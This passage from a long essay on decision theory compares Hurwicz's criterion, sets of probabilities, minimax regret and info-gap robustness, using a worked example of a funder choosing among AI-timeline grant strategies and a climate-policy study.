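| Split programme | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6a | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

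General capacity is the best choice when a is below 0.4, the split programme when it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and field-building when it is above 0.5. The crash programme is never the best choice, because the split programme has both a higher worst payoff (3 against 1) and a higher best payoff (9 against 8). These two best payoffs come in different states, but that makes no difference under Hurwicz's rule, so a funder who was nearly certain that AI would arrive soon could not express that belief by changing a.

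The scores have the same form as the expected values in the previous section, with a in place of the probability of each strategy's best outcome. Field-building, general capacity and the split programme do best in "later", so a replaces 1 − p. The crash programme does best in "soon", so a replaces p. A cautious funder, whose a is low, therefore judges each strategy as if its worse outcome were the more likely one. If a is 0.3, the funder judges the first three strategies as if AI had a 70 per cent chance of arriving soon, and the crash programme as if that chance were 30 per cent.

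Hurwicz also asked why anyone should look only at the extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives a simplified version of his answer, which he later refined with Arrow. It starts from four conditions:

- The chooser's ranking is consistent, so someone who ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C ranks A at least as high as C.
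- If one option is at least as good as another in every state, the chooser ranks it at least as high, and if it is better in every state, the chooser prefers it.
- Swapping payoffs between states makes no difference.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states makes no difference.

Anyone who accepts all four must be indifferent between any two options with the same best and worst payoffs. Suppose AI could arrive soon, in mid-century or late, and that one strategy is worth 0, 0 and 12 in those states while another is worth 0, 12 and 12. Reordering the second strategy's payoffs gives 12, 12 and 0. Each strategy now has the same payoff in the first two states, so the funder can merge them, leaving 0 and 12 for one strategy and 12 and 0 for the other. Another reordering makes these identical, so the original strategies tie.

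But 0, 12, 12 dominates 0, 0, 12, because it does much better in mid-century. The M-Phi post shows that the four conditions contradict each other if the chooser must always prefer a dominating option. So the funder has to give up one of the conditions. The easiest to give up is the one about swapping payoffs, which makes sense only if there is no reason to think one date more likely than another.

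The post's author rejected Hurwicz's focus on the extremes. The sequel, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), gives a weight to every rank, from the worst payoff to the best. Any positive weight on the middle payoff favours 0, 12, 12. But more states require more weights, and a reader commented under the first post that someone who refuses to use probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases. With only two dates, the generalised rule is the same as Hurwicz's.

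### What could justify a value of a

The four conditions don't determine a. One way to find it is to ask the funder about a bet worth 10 or 0 with unknown odds. The bet's Hurwicz score is 10a, so a funder who values it the same as a certain 3 has an a of 0.3. This measures the funder's attitude but doesn't justify it. It also seems odd that a grant meant to benefit everyone should depend on how cautious one official feels. Large enough stakes can also make the choice of a nearly irrelevant. If field-building were worth 12,000 in "later", it would win for any a above about 0.0004, so even a funder who gave the best case almost no weight would choose it.

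The economist and game theorist Binmore argues in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that only a = 1/2 is rational. He applies the rule to probabilities. In his example, a blind Martian at a roulette table has learned that low and high numbers each come up half the time. When a new player starts betting on odd and even, the Martian doesn't know how often low numbers are odd. "Low and odd" could then have any probability from 0 to 1/2, so its Hurwicz score is a/2. If a is 0.3, each of the four combinations scores 0.15, and they add up to only 0.6. If a is 1/2, each scores 0.25, and they add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do.

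Binmore derives a = 1/2 from an assumption about gambles that combine the unknown event with tosses of a weighted coin. The assumption always holds if the event has a probability, even one that nobody knows. Someone who thinks that the date of transformative AI has no probability could reject it. A funder who accepts it is still close to using probabilities. In the timeline table, a = 1/2 gives the same scores as treating early and late arrival as equally likely, with field-building and the split programme tied at 6. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal likelihood arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the odds have no more reason to think them equal than unequal.

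### Ellsberg's urns and sets of probabilities

Most planners know something about the odds, even if they cannot give an exact probability. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a choice that separates this partial knowledge from knowing the exact odds. Besides the three-colour urn in the previous section, it uses two urns with 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A person bets on the colour of the next ball drawn and wins $100 if they are right.

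Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whether they were betting on red or on black. No probabilities fit these answers. Preferring Urn II for red implies that red has a chance below half in Urn I, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, yet the two chances must add up to one. A minority preferred Urn I for both colours, which is just as inconsistent. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but noted that a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman strongly supported the pattern.

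Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the majority's choice by supposing that people hold a set of probabilities for Urn I and judge each bet by its lowest expected value in the set. For example, if someone thinks the share of red balls is between 40 and 60 per cent, a bet on either red or black from Urn I has a lowest expected value of $40, while either bet from Urn II is worth $50.

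Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person ranks actions in this way exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. Three are standard: a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and preferring an action that does at least as well in every state. The other two concern hedging, which is combining bets so that one wins when the other loses.

The first of these, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in Urn I wins half the time whatever the ratio of colours, so tossing the coin raises the bet's lowest value from $40 to $50.

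The other condition weakens a standard axiom related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that axiom, someone who prefers one action to another should still prefer it after mixing both with any third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action gives the same result in every state. Such an action cannot serve as a hedge, so it gives the person no reason to reverse their preference.

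This rule is the same as expected value if the set contains one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 1. A funder can therefore use partial knowledge without claiming more precision than they have. The table below assumes the funder can say only that p, the chance of early arrival, is between 0.2 and 0.6.

| Strategy | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
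| Crash programme | 1 + 7p | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Field-building | 12 − 12p | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| General capacity | 6 − p | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Split programme | 9 − 6p | 5.4 | 7.8 |

General capacity and the split programme tie at 5.4. Both have their lowest value at p = 0.6, so the tie depends on the top of the range. If the top were 0.55, the split programme would win by 5.7 to 5.45, and if it were 0.65, general capacity would win by 5.35 to 5.1. The bottom of the range affects only the crash programme, which would need a much higher value there to win. The funder therefore only has to decide how high the chance of early arrival could reasonably be, which is easier than estimating p. But that upper limit has to be fairly accurate, because the choice changes at 0.5 and again at 0.6.

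Although the two strategies tie at 5.4, the split programme is better than general capacity at every p below 0.6 and equal to it at 0.6, so a funder with this range has no reason to choose general capacity. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper by Gilboa and co-authors, distinguishes two standards that would apply here. A preference for one action over another is objectively rational if the first does at least as well under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high.

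The funder can reject the crash programme by the first standard, because the split programme beats it throughout the range, and can reject general capacity too. Of the two strategies left, field-building is better when p is below 0.5 and the split programme is better above 0.5. The split programme does better by the second standard. Greenblatt's complaint that a range of probabilities leads to paralysis applies to the first standard used alone with a very wide range. Here the range is narrow enough to rule out two of the four strategies, and the funder can use the second standard to choose between the other two.

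One can also apply Hurwicz's idea to the range by weighting the lowest and highest expected values. Any weight on the highest breaks the tie in favour of the split programme, and a weight above 0.25 favours field-building. But one must then choose a value for a as well as a range.

### When new information upsets the plan

A funder who works on AI for years will receive new information and choose again, which causes trouble for anyone who uses a set of probabilities. Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows how. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone has a ticket that wins if a yellow ball is drawn, and can add either red or black to it. Adding black gives them 60 winning balls out of 90, whatever the proportion. Adding red could leave them with only 30, if there are no yellow balls. If they judge by the lowest chance of winning, they add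 black.

Now suppose that before they choose, someone offers to tell them for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they win anyway. If it isn't, they have to compare red and black alone. The lowest chance for black is 0, because the urn may contain no black balls. The lowest chance for red is 1/3, when all 60 other balls are black. They will therefore choose red, although they had planned to choose black. Someone who foresees this would refuse the free information, because the original plan guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and switching to red could lower it to 1/3. A funder who judges strategies by their lowest expected value could refuse a free report on AI timelines for the same reason.

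Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that results like this count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They object to refusing information and to being influenced by sunk costs, which they think most economists would call absurd. Someone who uses expected value with a single probability and revises it in the standard way never has a reason to refuse free information.

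One reply is resolute choice, which means making the best plan at the start and keeping to it. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the resolute person still takes black. This keeps the 2/3 chance and makes the free information harmless. But black now has a lower worst-case chance of winning than red, and the only reason to take it is that the person once held a yellow ticket that can no longer win. This is the sunk-cost behaviour that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to. A funder could be resolute by signing ten-year grants that it cannot cancel, but then it could not change course when news about AI gave it a good reason to.

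The second reply restricts the set of probabilities so that later choices always match earlier plans. The set must allow any possible chance that the ball is not yellow to go with any possible chance of red given that it is not yellow. Both chances range from 1/3 to 1, so the person must allow red any chance from 1/9 to 1. This ignores the one proportion they know, that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. With this set they choose red from the start and don't change their mind later, but they no longer make the choice that the theory was meant to explain.

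Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts that ambiguity-averse people may refuse information, and argues that this results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. This is a reasonable defence in the urn example, because the person knows that the information will lead them to abandon a plan they prefer. It is less reassuring for a funder who expects to learn a great deal about AI in the next few years and wants to use what they learn.

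Nehring, an economist at the University of California, Davis, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories have failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he does not go back to expected value. He thinks a rational person facing unknown odds should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. He argues that robust choices depend on context and can therefore break the usual consistency conditions without being irrational. He considers ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response that appears when people force their choices to be consistent.

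## Minimax regret: limiting how far a strategy can fall short of the best one

A change to the timeline table shows why Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, found maximin too pessimistic. Suppose early AI is so dangerous that the world loses 1,000 points in "soon" whatever the funder does. The payoffs there become −992 for the crash programme, −995 for general capacity, −997 for the split programme and −1,000 for field-building. Every strategy then has its worst payoff in "soon", so a funder using maximin switches from general capacity to the crash programme, even though the money makes the same difference as before.

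Savage's remedy was to compare each payoff with the best one available in the same state. Sinn (1980) credits the idea to the economist Niehans as well, who published it in 1948. The gap between the two payoffs is the regret. If w(c, s) is the payoff of strategy c in state s, then:

Regret of c in s = highest payoff any strategy has in s − w(c, s)

The chooser finds each strategy's largest regret across the states and takes the strategy for which it is smallest. In the timeline table the best payoffs are 8 for "soon" and 12 for "later", so the regrets are:

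| Strategy | Soon | Later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 8 − 8 = 0 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 11 |
| Field-building | 8 − 0 = 8 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 8 |
| General capacity | 8 − 5 = 3 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 6 |
| Split programme | 8 − 3 = 5 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 5 |

The funder picks the split programme. Subtracting 1,000 from every payoff in "soon" also lowers the best payoff there by 1,000, so the regrets and the choice stay the same.

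*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a practical case where this helps. A British planner must decide how many power stations to build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. A hydrogen network would be expensive, but its cost would be the same however many power stations there were. That cost could determine the choice of a planner who minimises the worst total cost, but it cancels out of the regrets. Similarly, a funder using minimax regret does not have to estimate how bad early AI would be overall.

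Anderson and Zachary also compared the two approaches on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. The best possible rule here, choosing the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios, would give 0.325. In this simple setting, minimax regret came close to the best result without using the probabilities.

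Dominitz and Manski defend the rule because the largest regret measures how far an action can fall short of the best one, whatever the true state. A funder who backs the split programme knows, without a value for p, that no other strategy in the table would have done more than 5 points better. Anderson and Zachary add that public bodies like a clear-cut procedure because their decisions can make or lose a firm a great deal of money and they want to avoid any suspicion of favouritism. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, has used the rule under the name "least worst regret" in its yearly review of which grid projects to start.

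### How a rejected option can change the choice

Suppose someone proposes a fifth strategy, an emergency programme that puts everything into the next five years. Its payoff is 10 in the "soon" scenario and 0 in "later". The best payoff in "soon" rises from 8 to 10, so every other strategy's regret there rises by 2.

| Strategy | Soon | Later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 2 | 11 | 11 |
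| Field-building | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| General capacity | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Split programme | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Emergency programme | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The funder now chooses general capacity instead of the split programme, even though the outcomes of both are unchanged. The funder rejects the emergency programme because it has the largest regret in the table, but including it raises the best available result in "soon". That counts against the split programme, whose largest regret was in "soon", while general capacity's was in "later".

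If the emergency programme were worth 18 in "soon", the funder would choose the crash programme. Its largest regret would be 11, compared with 12 for the emergency programme, 13 for general capacity and 15 for the split programme. Someone who controlled the estimate for an option that the funder never takes could therefore steer the grant to any of three others. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made the choice by adding some new option.

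This matters when the people proposing the options have an interest in the result. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner builds projects X and Y if those are the only two on the list. If the list also includes a third project, Z, the planner builds only Y. A firm that wanted to stop X could propose Z without expecting to build it. Anderson and Zachary suggest that measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one would make this harder, because one extreme proposal has less effect on the median.

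A funder who uses expected value does not have this problem. When the emergency programme is added to the list, that funder chooses it if p is above about 0.56 and otherwise makes the same choice as before.

Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle, in which the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This needs at least three possible states of the world, such as AI arriving soon, in mid-century or later.

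| Strategy | Soon | Mid-century | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, A can fall 3 points short and B only 2, so the funder chooses B. By the same reasoning, the funder chooses C over B and A over C. When all three are available they tie, so this cycle is harmless if the funder sees the whole list at once. But a funder who considers proposals as they come in could keep switching.

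Minimax regret can also lead to an option that would not have the lowest expected cost under any set of probabilities. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, option x costs 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, option y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option z costs 5, 0 and 0. A planner using minimax regret picks x. But tossing a coin between y and z has expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than x's costs in every scenario. The planner can avoid the mistake by including such mixtures among the options, or by dividing a budget between y and z if costs rise in proportion to spending.

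### Milnor's axioms and the defenders' reply

The condition that minimax regret breaks is independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that a new option should not change the choice unless the chooser takes the new option. It sounds hard to give up, but the other rules break conditions that sound just as reasonable. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made an axiomatic study of rules for choosing without probabilities. His published version of 1954 shows that no rule meets all of the conditions on his list. Three of them are enough to show the conflict:

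- Bonus: adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff in one state should not change the choice.
- New option: adding an option should not change the choice unless the chooser takes it.
- Split state: dividing one state into two with identical payoffs should not change the choice.

| Rule | Bonus | New option | Split state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Maximin | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
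| Hurwicz | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Minimax regret | Meets | Breaks | Meets |

Treating all states as equally likely is the only rule that meets the bonus and new-option conditions, given some basic requirements such as a consistent ranking and ignoring the names of the states. Under this rule, though, the choice depends on how the funder divides the future into states. In the timeline table, field-building and the split programme tie at 6. If the funder divides "soon" into "within three years" and "three to seven years", with the same payoffs in both, the crash programme has the highest average, 5.67. If the funder divides "later" instead, field-building has the highest average, 8.

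TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) go through a similar list and conclude that all the criteria have failings. The lecturer preferred equal probabilities because he or she cared most about the new-option condition, but someone else could reasonably disagree about which failing matters least, since that judgement was made for one field. A funder who has evidence for unequal probabilities can meet all three conditions, because dividing "soon" into two states just splits its probability between them. Milnor's result is therefore a problem only for people who cannot or will not say that some states are more likely than others.

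Anderson and Zachary show that any rule that ranks options by a continuous function of their regrets, never rewards higher regret and meets the independence condition must amount to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. Changing a third option can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount in one state. Under the independence condition, this cannot change how those two rank, so the rule must trade off regret in one state against regret in another at a fixed rate. These rates act as the probabilities.

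Defenders of minimax regret reply that the rule meets a weaker condition, which the economist Jörg Stoye used in his axioms for it. If in every state some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless the chooser takes it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers become more likely to buy a product when a clearly worse version of it appears beside it. For example, adding a strategy worth 7 in "soon" and 0 in "later" to the timeline table leaves the other strategies' regrets unchanged. Only an option that raises the best payoff in some state can change them. This makes sense on Manski's view of regret, because a funder who got 3 in "soon" was further from the best if a payoff of 10 was possible.

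I find no flaw in this reply, but it is weaker for a short list of proposals. Dominitz and Manski assume that the set of possible actions is fixed in advance, whereas a funder's list contains only the grants people have thought to propose, so its best payoff depends on who contributed to it.

Savage later stopped supporting minimax rules. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he counted them among the poorly founded methods of frequentist statistics, the school that avoids assigning probabilities to hypotheses.

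### Is minimax regret as averse to ambiguity as maximin?

Critics also object that minimax regret replaces one extremely cautious rule with another. Both rules satisfy the uncertainty-aversion condition from the previous section, which favours hedging. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) finds that regret rules satisfy it in general.

Ellsberg's $100 bets show that minimax regret and maximin still differ. Urn I has an unknown mix of red and black balls, and Urn II is evenly mixed. If someone can bet on either colour from either urn, a bet on red from Urn I falls $100 short of the best bet when every ball in Urn I is black. A bet from Urn II can fall only $50 short, so minimax regret favours Urn II, as maximin does. But if the only bets on offer are red from Urn I and red from Urn II, the Urn I bet falls $50 short when Urn I is all black, and the Urn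 II bet falls $50 short when Urn I is all red. Minimax regret then ranks the two bets equally, while maximin still favours Urn II.

The two rules also treat large gains differently. Raising field-building's payoff in "later" to 12,000 left maximin's choice unchanged, but a funder using minimax regret would switch to field-building, because every other strategy could fall thousands short of it.

But this sensitivity to large gains has a drawback, because minimax regret doesn't take into account how likely each state is. Suppose the funder adds a third, bizarre state in which some odd project is worth 100 and everything else is worth 0. The project is worth nothing in "soon" or "later". Its largest regret is 12 and every other strategy's is 100, so the funder would back it even if the odds of the bizarre state were one in a billion.

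The funder would leave such a state off the list, but doing so requires judging how likely it is. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that when a planner has n continuous quantities to set and the costs are well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. With a single quantity, such as the share of a budget that goes to field-building, at most two scenarios determine it.

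One remedy is to use a range of probabilities, as in the previous section, and minimise the largest expected regret over that range. In the timeline table, the best payoffs in the two states average 8p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 4p, so a strategy's expected regret is 12 − 4p minus its expected value.

| Strategy | Expected regret | Largest when p is 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 11 − 11p | 8.8 |
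| Field-building | 8p | 4.8 |
| General capacity | 6 − 3p | 5.4 |
| Split programme | 3 + 2p | 4.2 |

The split programme wins under minimax regret, whereas it tied with general capacity when the funder compared lowest expected values. It still wins after the emergency programme is added, with a maximum regret of 5.4 against 5.8 for general capacity. If the range shrinks to a single p, minimax regret picks the same strategy as expected value, because the strategy with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff.

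Even with a range of probabilities, the choice can still change when the list of options changes. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who thinks her opponent will make a certain move with a probability between 0.25 and 1. With four actions available, she is indifferent between three. When one of those three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the other two. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) presents a newer version of the rule for people who will learn from data before they act. This version keeps Stoye's weaker condition and also requires choices to respect the sure-thing principle across the results the data might show.

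### Choosing a climate policy by regret

Climate economists have applied minimax regret to a problem that, like AI strategy, involves long periods, disputed models and large stakes. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) uses it to choose a path for cutting global carbon dioxide emissions. The paper combines five published models of how population and the economy develop, two of how the climate responds to emissions, two of what cutting emissions costs, and five of how much damage warming does, which makes 100 combinations.

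For each combination, they computed the emissions path with the highest expected welfare, averaging over the uncertain numbers inside that model. This gave 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy in all 100 combinations, treating each one as a possible state of the world, and measured how much less welfare it produced than the policy designed for that state. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts emissions to zero in 2050 and removes carbon dioxide from the air after that. About 80 per cent of the candidates reach zero only after 2050, and 30 per cent only after 2100.

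Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all pairs of policies and states, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

The choice is strict because emitting too much causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was optimal caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently, instead of reducing output only in the year it happens. Economists disagree about those models, and whether to include them has a large effect on the result.

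Rennels and colleagues also computed a policy that maximises average welfare, treating all 100 combinations as equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. They attribute the difference to moving from expected value to a regret-averse rule.

The rule may not explain most of the gap. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. On a fixed list, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare with equal probabilities, so using expected value with those probabilities to choose among the 100 candidates would also have led to a policy that reaches zero in 2050. The slower policy was not one of the 100, because they designed it separately. The thirty-year gap could therefore come largely from which policies were on the list.

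The study does avoid the kind of menu dependence in the emergency-programme example. Its list already includes the policy designed for each state, so adding another policy should not raise the best welfare in any state or change the regrets of the other policies. But an added policy could still have the smallest maximum regret, and the study did not include the slower policy in its comparison.

The study is also limited because its policies do not change as people learn more, and because only two models of the cost of cutting emissions were suitable. These models differ in when carbon removal becomes possible. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to later generations, generally made the policies less strict but did not change the main findings.

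A similar study of AI policy would need a model for each state that could turn a policy into a payoff, and a way to compute the best policy for that state. Climate economists could take all these parts from published models, but an AI planner has much less to draw on. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of the value of the future, for instance, are probabilities for three dates and do not include how those probabilities would change under different policies. Dominitz and Manski's paper on superintelligence does not attempt such a study, because it is about how well machines could cope with missing data. For now, an AI planner can calculate regrets from a small table of judgements, or use regret as one measure in computer stress tests that vary those judgements thousands of times.

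## Robust satisficing and info-gap: doing well enough over the widest range of error

A funder who cannot tell which strategy is best could look for one that is good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and in the 1950s he described it as a way of searching when options turn up one at a time. Someone selling a house can set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it. They may miss a better offer, but they avoid a longer wait and don't have to work out after every offer whether to hold out for another.

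The funder can see all four strategies in the timeline table at once, so satisficing can't be justified here as a way to cut short a search. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, note that satisficing is much more contentious in such cases. The philosopher Michael Slote defended it with a fairy tale in which a dying man gets one wish and asks that his family be comfortably well off, although he could have made them richer and would have preferred to. It is hard to see why he should not ask for more.

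Robust satisficing gives a better reason for accepting less, which is that forecasts may be wrong. A funder who looks for the strategy that reaches a set threshold over the widest range of conditions is maximising the room for error instead of the result. In his *Info-Gap Theory* slides, Ben-Haim puts this as "Optimize robustness; satisfice goals".

### An estimate, a horizon of error and a required result

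Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory out of his work on the reliability of mechanical structures. An information gap, as he explained on the research blog Integration and Implementation Insights (2019), is the difference between what someone knows and what they need to know to decide responsibly. An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- A best estimate of the unknown quantity.
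- A family of sets around the estimate. Each set contains every value within an error h of the estimate. If h is 0, the set contains only the estimate, and each larger h gives a set that includes all the smaller ones. Nobody has to say how large h could get.
- A required result, q, which is the least that the chooser can accept.

The analyst also needs a way to calculate each strategy's result from the unknown quantity. The robustness function then gives:

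Robustness of a strategy at q = the largest h for which the strategy's result is at least q for every value within h of the estimate

A strategy that misses q even when the estimate is exactly right has a robustness of 0.

*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) starts with a beam supported at each end. An engineer has estimated the load per metre but does not know how far off the estimate could be. If the error is at most h, the bending moment, which is greatest at the middle of the beam, can reach (estimated load + h) × length² ÷ 8. As an illustration, suppose that the beam is 2 metres long, the estimated load is 100 newtons per metre and the beam fails at 80 newton-metres. Then (100 + h) × 4 ÷ 8 = 80, so the beam can withstand an error of up to 60 newtons per metre. Keeping the bending moment below 65 newton-metres would allow an error of only 30, and keeping it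 to 50, the value the estimate predicts, would allow none.

In info-gap analyses generally, a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error, and a requirement equal to the predicted result leaves none.

Ben-Haim leaves h open because he doubts that anyone can put limits on what people will discover. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he takes this argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper. People act on what they know, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully predict how people will behave. Probabilistic models have the same problem, since their probabilities come from past behaviour. For example, when transformative AI arrives depends on discoveries that researchers have not yet made.

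### How wrong can an estimate of 0.3 be?

Suppose the funder cares about expected value, and its best estimate of p, the probability that AI arrives soon, is 0.3. If that estimate could be off by as much as 0.2, p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. If it could be off by as much as 0.7, p could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Expected value at p = 0.3 | Reaches q when p is | Robustness, q = 5 | Robustness, q = 5.6 | Robustness, q = 7 |
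|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 3.1 | at least (q − 1)/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Field-building | 8.4 | at most 1 − q/12 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| General capacity | 5.7 | at most 6 − q | 0.70 (every p) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Split programme | 7.2 | at most (9 − q)/6 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

If the funder needs 5, general capacity is the most robust strategy, because it is worth at least 5 whatever p is. The split programme becomes the most robust when the required value q rises above 5.4, and field-building does when q rises above 6. Above 8.4, no strategy has any robustness.

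So two funders who agree on the payoffs, the estimate and the rule will still choose differently if one needs 5 and the other needs 7. Ben-Haim thinks they should, because "the right choice depends on what you need". There is no reason to change current practice if it reliably meets the need, or to keep it if it clearly doesn't.

Field-building also shows that a strategy can be robust even when its predicted result has no robustness. At an estimate of p = 0.3, it has the highest expected value, 8.4, but it would fall short of that if p were even slightly higher. It is also the most robust strategy for every requirement q between 6 and 8.4, so a funder who uses info-gap with a q in that range would make the same grant as one who maximises expected value.

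The hard part is choosing q. Sometimes an explicit requirement sets it, as when a regulator limits the probability of failure to one in a million per year. Ben-Haim adds that people who say they want the maximum often turn out to need less. The owner of a firm may want it to last as long as possible but be content with another 40 years. A philanthropic funder has no regulator to set q, but it can base q on its other uses for the money. If a grant to another cause would do as much good as 5.6 points, 5.6 is a natural value for q.

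The funder would need to know q quite precisely, because the choice changes at q = 5.4 and again at q = 6. At q = 5.4, general capacity and the split programme both meet the requirement until p exceeds 0.6. At q = 6, the split programme and field-building both meet it until p exceeds 0.5. The best choice under expected value changes at the same two values of p, so choosing q has much the same effect as choosing which value of p to guard against.

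Ben-Haim's second function, opportuneness, is about good surprises:

Opportuneness of a strategy = the smallest h for which some value within h of the estimate would give a windfall result

A lower opportuneness is better because a smaller favourable error is enough to reach a windfall. Suppose the funder would count an expected value of 9 as a windfall. Field-building reaches it if p is 0.25, so its opportuneness is 0.05. The split programme reaches it only if p is 0, so its opportuneness is 0.30. General capacity and the crash programme never reach it.

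Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties, or giving up a little robustness for a much better chance of a windfall. At q = 5.6, for instance, a funder who picks field-building instead of the split programme loses 0.03 of robustness but needs an error of only 0.05, rather than 0.30, for a windfall. At q = 5 the funder would give up much more robustness, because general capacity is completely safe but can never bring a windfall.

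### Sniedovich's case against info-gap

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned against info-gap in Australia since the end of 2006. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that Ben-Haim designed the theory for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a wild guess, but robustness measures only how far one can move from that guess before something goes wrong. Nothing in the theory implies that the truth is likely to be near the estimate. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) adds that engineers and mathematicians have used the same measure since the 1960s under the name "radius of stability". They used it for small disturbances around a value they had reason to trust.

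The crash programme has a robustness of 0 at q = 5.6, because it falls short at the estimate of p = 0.3. But it is the only strategy that reaches 5.6 if p is above about 0.66. The analysis doesn't show the funder this, because it covers values of p only up to 0.57, where the split programme fails.

Ben-Haim replied in 2012 that starting from the analyst's models does not make the theory local. The analyst can be confident only near the models if the robustness is small, but over a wide area if it is large. Deciding what counts as large is a judgement, like others that risk analysts make.

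How much the objection matters in the timeline table depends on q. If the requirement is 5 or less, general capacity reaches it at every p, so the estimate makes no difference. If the requirement is 5.6, moving the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the robustness of the other three strategies and leaves the split programme in the lead. But a funder whose estimate was 0.7 would choose the crash programme, because it would be the only one with any robustness, and that only 0.04. Ord's 1 in 5 and Greenblatt's 50 per cent lead to the same choice at this requirement, so a funder could act without deciding between them. A funder who takes 0.7 seriously cannot rely on an analysis that starts at 0.3, and should at least repeat it from several estimates.

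Sniedovich's other main claim is that info-gap is a form of maximin. A maximin chooser picks an option assuming an opponent will then pick the worst state. In Sniedovich's version, the chooser picks both a strategy and an h, and the opponent picks any p within h of the estimate. The chooser wants the largest possible h, but the strategy must reach q whichever p the opponent picks. The solution is exactly the info-gap choice, so I think Sniedovich's proof is right.

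Ben-Haim answers that minimising the worst damage makes sense for someone who can say what the worst case is, while info-gap is for someone who cannot. This could be because scientists disagree about how wrong their climate models could be, or because nobody knows what a new species will do to an ecosystem. He accepts that the two methods sometimes recommend the same policy.

The timeline table supports both of them. If a funder is sure that p is no higher than 0.6 and compares lowest expected values, general capacity and the split programme tie at 5.4. They also tie for a funder who requires an expected value of at least 5.4, because both meet that requirement for any p up to 0.6, an error of 0.3. Ben-Haim is right that the two funders start from different information, since the first supplies a limit on p and the second a required expected value. But the second funder still has to decide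 whether 0.6 is far enough from the estimate of 0.3 to be safe, and I don't see how to do that without some view of which values of p are plausible.

### When a robust choice is also a good bet

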